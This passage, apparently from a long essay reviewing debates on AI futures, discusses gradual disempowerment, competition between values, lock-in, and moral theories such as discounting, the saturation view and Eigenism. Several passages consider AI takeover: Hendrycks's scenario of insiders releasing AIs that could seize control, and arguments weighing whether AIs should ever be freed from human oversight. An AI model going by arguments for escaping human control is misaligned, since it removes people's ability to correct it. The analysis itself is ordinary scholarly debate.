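Human values might also lose their influence without any hostile AI or sudden breakthrough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that this could happen through many small steps, as people lose influence over the economy, culture and government. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Markets may increasingly serve AIs as AIs control more of the money. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress.

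In this story, every AI could do what its owner asked, and the aligned future could still slowly come to resemble an unaligned one. Alignment could therefore succeed at first but have little effect on stasis. On this account, *p* depends on whether people keep their political and economic power after their work stops being useful, and training AIs to be obedient doesn't guarantee that.

### When good values are a handicap

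In *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith considers whether good values would be outcompeted even if people solved the technical problem of alignment. He first distinguishes work from the values that direct it. Parents can hire a guard to protect their children, and humans could likewise have AIs trade and fight on their behalf. Human values could therefore still be competitive even if human workers can't compete with AIs.

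Good values can be a disadvantage in two ways. First, it may be harder to train AIs to pursue good aims than to pursue something easy to measure, such as clicks. Better alignment techniques could remove that difficulty. Second, some good aims may be a disadvantage even when AIs pursue them faithfully. Carlsmith worries most about the second problem.

He thinks arms races are an easier problem, because the rivals can agree to stop and better technology may help them keep their word. Locusts have no reason to agree. A paperclip maker would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips, but a locust would burn it.

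If good values are a handicap only because they call for consumption, patience removes the handicap. Shulman's Eudaimonians, for instance, can delay their consumption until the race is over. But several of the handicaps on Carlsmith's list apply during the race. People with good values may refuse to lie, steal, or win by methods that cause great suffering. They may have frail humans to protect. They may stop to think while less cautious rivals press ahead. They may also have to devote resources to preventing value drift, which rivals don't need to do if they don't care what their successors want.

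The resources needed to prevent drift are a particular problem for patient owners, because they must keep the same values for as long as they wait. If copying and error correction let them do this with few resources, good values can survive for billions of years, but so can any others. If it takes many resources, patient owners will either fall behind or lose the values they were waiting to act on. Shulman's answer to the locust problem therefore relies on much the same technology as lock-in does.

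How much a handicap matters depends on how much growth is left. Suppose two owners start with equal resources, and one grows more slowly by a fraction *h* because of its scruples. By the time the faster owner has multiplied its resources by F, the slower one has

F⁻ʰ

times as much as its rival. If F is 10³⁰, a handicap of 1 per cent leaves the slower owner with half as much as the faster one, and a handicap of 10 per cent leaves it with a thousandth. This assumes exponential growth throughout. When growth comes only from steady expansion through space, the penalty is much smaller. Small scruples are therefore affordable because growth has limits, but large ones might not be.

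When neither patience nor bargaining works, Carlsmith thinks the remaining option is to stop locusts from arising or becoming powerful. This might require banning the creation of certain minds, or limiting reproduction and settlement. It would also take great foresight, because ordinary agents can slowly become more like locusts as they come to value growth for its own sake. A government able to prevent all this could become tyrannical or stagnant. Carlsmith finds this frightening, but he still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of such control.

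He admits that picking whichever rival would do best against good values is a bit of a cheat, since real competition may never produce that rival. Other bad value systems may have their own scruples and weaknesses. One commenter thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that space combat mostly favours defenders, so leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. If Su is near zero and nothing else changes the owners' values, that makes *p* about 0.8. The commenter was about as worried that a small group might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, and that a rush to launch probes might favour people who don't stop to reflect.

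### Whether markets and voters could correct a bad start

A bad start matters less if later generations can correct it. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions for making such corrections, even in a civilisation of humans and AIs spread across much of the reachable universe. They compare those who fear lock-in to Marx, who saw real dangers in early industry but didn't foresee how liberal societies would respond. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moves resources to people who will pay more for them, and an owner who hoards a resource gives others a reason to invent a substitute. Voters can break up monopolies. They don't need to know the best policy, as long as they can tell when things are going badly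 and remove those in charge.

Much of this correction relies on growth. Carnegie's steel mattered less as new industries grew up around it, but once growth stops, nobody will invent a substitute for energy. Goldstein and Salib argue that even owners who each want every galaxy, and so seem to have nothing to trade, could gain by specialising and innovating. If one studied propulsion and the other computing, for example, fewer galaxies would slip out of reach before anyone got to them. These gains also end when growth does. The initial division of resources still matters even with trade, because people who start with more can pay more.

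Goldstein and Salib point out that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. No such institution has ever existed, and elections, individual rights and the separation of powers help to prevent one. This is a good reply to the simplest version of the argument, but Forethought thinks lock-in could happen without a single dominant power. Individual countries could lock in their own values at home, and strong defences could then keep them secure from one another indefinitely.

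They also think *Gradual Disempowerment* underestimates voters. They expect people who lose their jobs to AI to vote to tax its profits and share the money, which would keep those people the economy's main customers. They aren't persuaded by the comparison with oil states, whose rulers can neglect their citizens, because those states own the oil, while a state that taxed privately owned AIs would still need the owners' cooperation. Their argument is strong as long as elections decide who controls the police and the army, but weaker if AIs do the policing and can collect taxes without anyone's help.

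Goldstein and Salib recognise that letting AIs vote could undermine elections, since anyone who could afford enough computing power could create millions of loyal voters. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that serve only one person, or capping the share of votes that AIs can cast. Many such rules would have to go into a constitution that ordinary majorities couldn't change. If the constitution lasted for billions of years, it would be a kind of lock-in, but of procedures rather than goals.

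They do give a reason not to lock in good values by force. In their example, a small group with good morals might seize power and have a 20 per cent chance of achieving half of all possible value, or 10 per cent in expectation. A liberal society certain to achieve 45 per cent would be much better.

The weight Goldstein and Salib would give to (Sa − Su) depends on what makes a life go well. In their economic arguments, they measure welfare by how well people satisfy their preferences. By that measure, selfish owners whose values never change can still create a great deal of value by trading, and the gap between the futures may be small to begin with if unaligned AIs join the market. Goldstein and Salib therefore reject Carlsmith's assumption that a good future needs people who aim at the good. They allow that lock-in might be more worrying if welfare consists of something else, such as pleasure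 or friendship. A perfectly efficient market would still supply what its richest customers wanted, even if that was galaxies full of shrines rather than pleasure or friendship.

Markets and elections also can't correct an AI that has taken power alone. If Goldstein and Salib are right, small errors in the values of AIs that share power with others may do little lasting harm, and misalignment matters most for stasis when it leads to a takeover.

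## Moral views on which neither phase dominates

The formula V = G + S assumes that a good life adds the same value regardless of who lives it, when they live, or how many similar lives there are. Many moral views reject at least one of these assumptions, which changes the comparison between growth and stasis.

### People alive now

Some moral views give weight only, or mainly, to people who already exist. On these views, it matters whether the people alive when advanced AI arrives survive and prosper, but large numbers of happy people in the far future add little or no value in either phase. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett calls this the near-termist view and finds it about as compelling as total utilitarianism. He notes that people who care about the far future might also act on it if they expect the effects of their actions to fade over time.

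Alignment is clearly valuable on this view, because an AI that shares people's preferences will try to keep them alive. Barnett is much less keen on slowing AI down. He expects AI to make people far richer and perhaps to extend their lives, and anyone who dies during a delay would miss these benefits. He relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on how quickly the enjoyment of wealth levels off. The gains from AI can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction if enjoyment rises with the logarithm of consumption, but even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk if enjoyment has an upper limit. Longer lives can justify a large risk in either case. For example, someone with forty years left would break even on a one-in-three risk of death if surviving gave them sixty years instead.

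Barnett concludes that delaying AI is probably bad for existing people if the chance of extinction, or something similarly bad, is below one in three. He makes an exception for a brief pause that would make AI much safer, but doubts that a pause would do so.

His threshold applies to the choice between risky AI and no AI at all, whereas a delay only postpones the benefits. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, and the gains from AI are so large that all that matters to people is living to see them. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk below about 9.3 per cent, and a ten-year delay if it lowers the risk below about 3 per cent. So the case for delay depends mostly on how much each year of delay reduces the risk.

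If AI cured ageing, some people alive today might live into stasis, and the far future would matter for their sake. But only about eight billion people are alive today. If their enjoyment levels off as they get more resources, a small part of one galaxy might serve them almost as well as all the galaxies within reach.

It may also be unclear who counts as an existing person. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley considers cases in which one person divides into two. He argues that person-affecting views either face the same problems as their rivals or are not so person-affecting after all. Digital minds would make such cases common. If someone alive today made a billion copies of herself and they all counted as existing people, enormous populations would matter again on these views.

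Barnett distinguishes this from wanting the human species to continue for its own sake. On that view, delaying a cure for ageing by a century could be acceptable if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions of people would die in the meantime. He rejects the view as speciesist. On this view, alignment is very important but neither phase has special weight, because the survival of a modest human population would preserve most of what matters.

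### Discounting

Economists often give future benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of *r* per year, a benefit in *t* years counts for

1 / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

times as much as the same benefit today. Suppose *r* is only 0.1 per cent and stasis begins in a million years. Its first year then has a weight of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Even if every year of stasis contained 10¹⁰⁰ times as much welfare as the world does today, an endless stasis would count for only about 10⁻³³¹ times as much as the present year.

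Discounting removes the later part of the growth phase as well, including the settlement of distant galaxies. But it doesn't remove a stasis that begins soon. Suppose output grows exponentially at a rate *g*, higher than *r*, for a couple of centuries and then levels off. If welfare is proportional to output, stasis accounts for roughly

1 − *r* / *g*

of the discounted total. With a doubling every fifteen years and a discount rate of 1 per cent, that is about 78 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the first few centuries of stasis, so what matters is how people and AIs use the resources near Earth.

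Discounting also increases the loss from delay. At 1 per cent a year, postponing everything by a year loses 1 per cent of its value, whereas Greenblatt estimated the loss without discounting at about one part in ten billion.

The standard objection to discounting future welfare is that the date of an experience doesn't affect how good or bad it is. At 1 per cent a year, one death today would outweigh 20,000 equally bad deaths in a thousand years, although each of those people would lose just as much. It makes sense to discount money, since people may be richer later and an extra dollar would help them less, and to allow for the chance that the future never arrives or that our influence on it fades. But neither is a reason to care less about welfare itself. Uncertainty doesn't justify a constant rate either, because the risk would fall if values locked in.

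### Copies that add less and less

On the total view, the best use of a fixed amount of energy is to find the mind that turns it into happiness most efficiently and make as many copies as possible. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which MacAskill drafted from joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, offers a theory that avoids this conclusion.

MacAskill imagines a map of every possible kind of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own place and a small area around it. The first few good experiences in an area add a lot of brightness, but later ones add less and less, up to a limit. On this view, the value of a world is the total brightness across the map, minus a separate total for bad experiences.

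In a toy version that ignores the light reaching neighbouring areas, an area that receives *x* units of happiness contributes *x* / (*x* + 1) to the total. Suppose stasis contains a million units of happiness, all of one kind, while growth contains only a thousand, spread evenly over a hundred kinds. Stasis alone would then be worth just under 1, and growth about 91. A varied growth phase can therefore be worth far more than a uniform stasis, even with a thousandth of its happiness. But if the million units in stasis were spread evenly over a thousand kinds, stasis would be worth about 999.

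The total value is also no longer the sum of G and S. If stasis repeated the hundred kinds of experience from the growth phase, with 10,000 units of each, it would add only about 9 to the growth phase's value of 91.

In these examples, variety matters even at very small numbers. MacAskill prefers a version in which value rises almost in proportion to happiness until there are enormous numbers of near-copies. For example, he suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit. With the simple curve above, a uniform stasis could then be worth as much as 10³⁶ different experiences of the same quality, and the growth phase would have to contain more than that to be worth more.

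The growth phase may lack variety too. Competition favours the cheapest worker for each job, and employers could copy that worker as many times as they want. The best reason to expect variety is that technology keeps changing, so the minds that use it may change too. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises MacAskill's picture of a map whose structure is fixed in advance. If variety is valuable partly because it involves discovering new kinds of experience, that favours the growth phase, because most discoveries happen then.

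The saturation view also changes which AIs would make good owners of resources. An AI that filled the reachable universe with one kind of blissful mind would do very well by total utilitarian standards but poorly on the saturation view. Many owners with different tastes might do better, even if most were selfish, as long as they created good experiences. These owners could be humans with aligned AIs or a society of unaligned AIs, so having many owners might matter more than alignment.

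*Replication Ethics* (2017) also questions the value of copies. It argues that sufficiently similar lives are worth little more than the same number of identical ones, and warns against accidentally building an AI that tries to fill the future with as many emulated human lives as possible.

Judging a world by its average welfare might seem another way to stop numbers from dominating. But *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that they still matter when there is a large enough background population, such as past animals or distant aliens. If *Z* background lives have average welfare *c*, adding *n* lives with average welfare *w* changes the overall average by

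*n* × (*w* − *c*) / (*n* + *Z*)

When *Z* is much larger than *n*, doubling the number of lives almost doubles the difference they make, so a vast stasis phase can still outweigh the growth phase. Lives that are good but worse than the background average reduce the value of whichever phase contains them.

The view that variety matters faces several objections. Raising everyone in a world of varied lives to the welfare level of the best-off person seems to make that world better. Replacing them all with copies of that person would then leave every welfare level the same. Anyone who thinks the original world was better than the world of copies must deny either that raising everyone's welfare was an improvement or that only welfare levels matter. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's post, suspects that people prefer variety because they can't help imagining that the copies would be bored.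 Another reader, Tobias Häberli, objects that a deeply happy life would add almost nothing if enough similar lives existed elsewhere, perhaps on planets we will never see. MacAskill has replied that he offers his view as an alternative for people who dislike what the total view implies, and does not claim that it is better.

### When suffering counts for more

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view concerns suffering. If the badness of suffering levels off as the value of happiness does, one more victim of torture makes a world that already contains enough similar torture almost no worse. But if it grows without limit, preventing the worst futures can outweigh everything else.

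Suffering-focused views accept something like the second result. The philosopher Simon Knutsson thinks it would be immoral to make some people happier if that makes someone else suffer, and that a moral theory should not favour such trade-offs. If happiness can never make up for suffering, neither phase can be worth more than zero, and the best future may be an empty one.

A weaker version gives suffering extra weight. Suppose a unit of suffering counts a thousand times as much as a unit of happiness, and an owner uses 99.9 per cent of resources for bliss and 0.1 per cent in ways that cause equally intense suffering. On a scale where using everything for bliss is worth 100, this future is worth −0.1. Reducing the share used for bliss to 90 per cent and leaving the difference idle would lower the value by about 10, while halving the suffering would raise it by 50. On this view, alignment matters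 mainly if it prevents cruelty, war and careless experiments.

Alignment might even increase suffering. If MIRI is right that unaligned AIs would probably feel nothing, their future could contain less suffering than one full of humans and digital people. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik notes that human-inspired computations may involve more of what we recognise as suffering, because the minds would be more like ours. But he also thinks humans are probably more compassionate than the average civilisation.

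He uses made-up numbers to ask whether it would be better to leave space to aliens. Suppose colonisation under humane values causes 0.5 units of suffering, while colonisation by aliens or uncaring AIs causes 1. If humane values have an even chance of losing control, colonisation from Earth causes 0.75 units on average. Colonising then causes less suffering than staying at home only if the chance that aliens would otherwise settle the region is above 75 per cent. MacAskill's guess for a similar probability was about 50 per cent. With these numbers alignment still helps, because each percentage point of probability shifted from uncaring to humane control prevents 0.005 units of suffering. If uncaring AIs caused no suffering, the same shift would add 0.005 units.

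Tomasik doesn't recommend trying to stop colonisation. He thinks the attempt would probably fail, and that people who want to reduce suffering would do better to offer a compromise, such as accepting expansion in return for safeguards like limits on simulations that contain suffering. He is also unconvinced that humanity should expand now and rely on later generations to stop if expansion proves harmful, since those generations may not do the right thing.

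### Hendrycks's objection to counting happy AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks it is dangerous to judge AI policy by how many happy minds might eventually exist. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he argues that total utilitarianism could recommend replacing humanity, because it counts everyone's welfare equally, whatever their species. If AIs can feel more pleasure per watt than humans, giving them all the resources produces the most total welfare. Philosophers call such a being a "utility monster", and most people find the conclusion appalling.

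Hendrycks considers a compromise from Shulman and Bostrom, in which AIs get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep 0.01 per cent. He doesn't find it reassuring, because nobody can control the outcome that precisely. He thinks utilitarians might risk human extinction if guaranteeing human survival meant giving up the chance of a vast, blissful AI civilisation. In his example, the public votes to keep humans in charge, but utilitarians at an AI company might see this as locking in a poor future and release AIs that could take over.

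He calls this an insider threat. He says many influential people at AI companies have roots in effective altruism, a movement he describes as aligned with utilitarianism. He also cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs will be morally superior. He thinks the government should eventually block utilitarians' influence over AI development, and that AIs should follow common-sense morality.

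He offers Eigenism as a formal theory of that morality. It holds that people should give more weight to those more closely connected to them. *Eigenism* (2026) measures connection by shared information and divides the credit for anything shared among everyone who shares it. This puts an upper limit on the value that a huge population of barely happy newcomers can add. Under Eigenism, the size of stasis would matter much less, and its inhabitants' resemblance to us much more.

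That could justify preferring an aligned future, but the theory has serious problems. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that it gives people more reason to care about someone who happens to share their favourite colour. Since copies divide a fixed amount of concern, making vast numbers of extra copies of someone in agony would hardly be bad if enough already existed. This is much the same problem as MacAskill's. Rejecting the utility monster also doesn't require Eigenism, since one could hold that people have a right not to be killed or replaced, however much happiness would result.

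Utilitarians also have replies. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion of the essay, one commenter points out that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own goals, which need not include anyone's well-being, so even someone who wanted a universe full of happy AIs would have to solve alignment first. Another replies that an AI might aim at its own well-being and achieve it. A third complains that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, though slave owners would also have disliked where it led.

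The best reply to Hendrycks is that utilitarians would gain very little by releasing AIs from human control at once. Greenblatt estimates that delaying expansion for a thousand years while humans kept control would lose about one ten-millionth of the reachable resources. Waiting would therefore be better if it could avoid even a one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance that the AIs would waste everything. Reserving 0.01 per cent of resources for humans would also give up very little to guard against a bad outcome. The conflict Hendrycks describes is real only if human control would be permanent and would prevent most of the good that AIs could do. Someone who was convinced of both, and confident that the AIs were good, might still release them.

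Hendrycks is more convincing about who should decide. Axios (November 2026) reported that leaders of AI companies have publicly disagreed over whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. An employee who acted alone on an estimate of D would be risking everyone's lives on it. Barnett thinks D could be negative, and MIRI thinks it could be nearly the whole value of the future.
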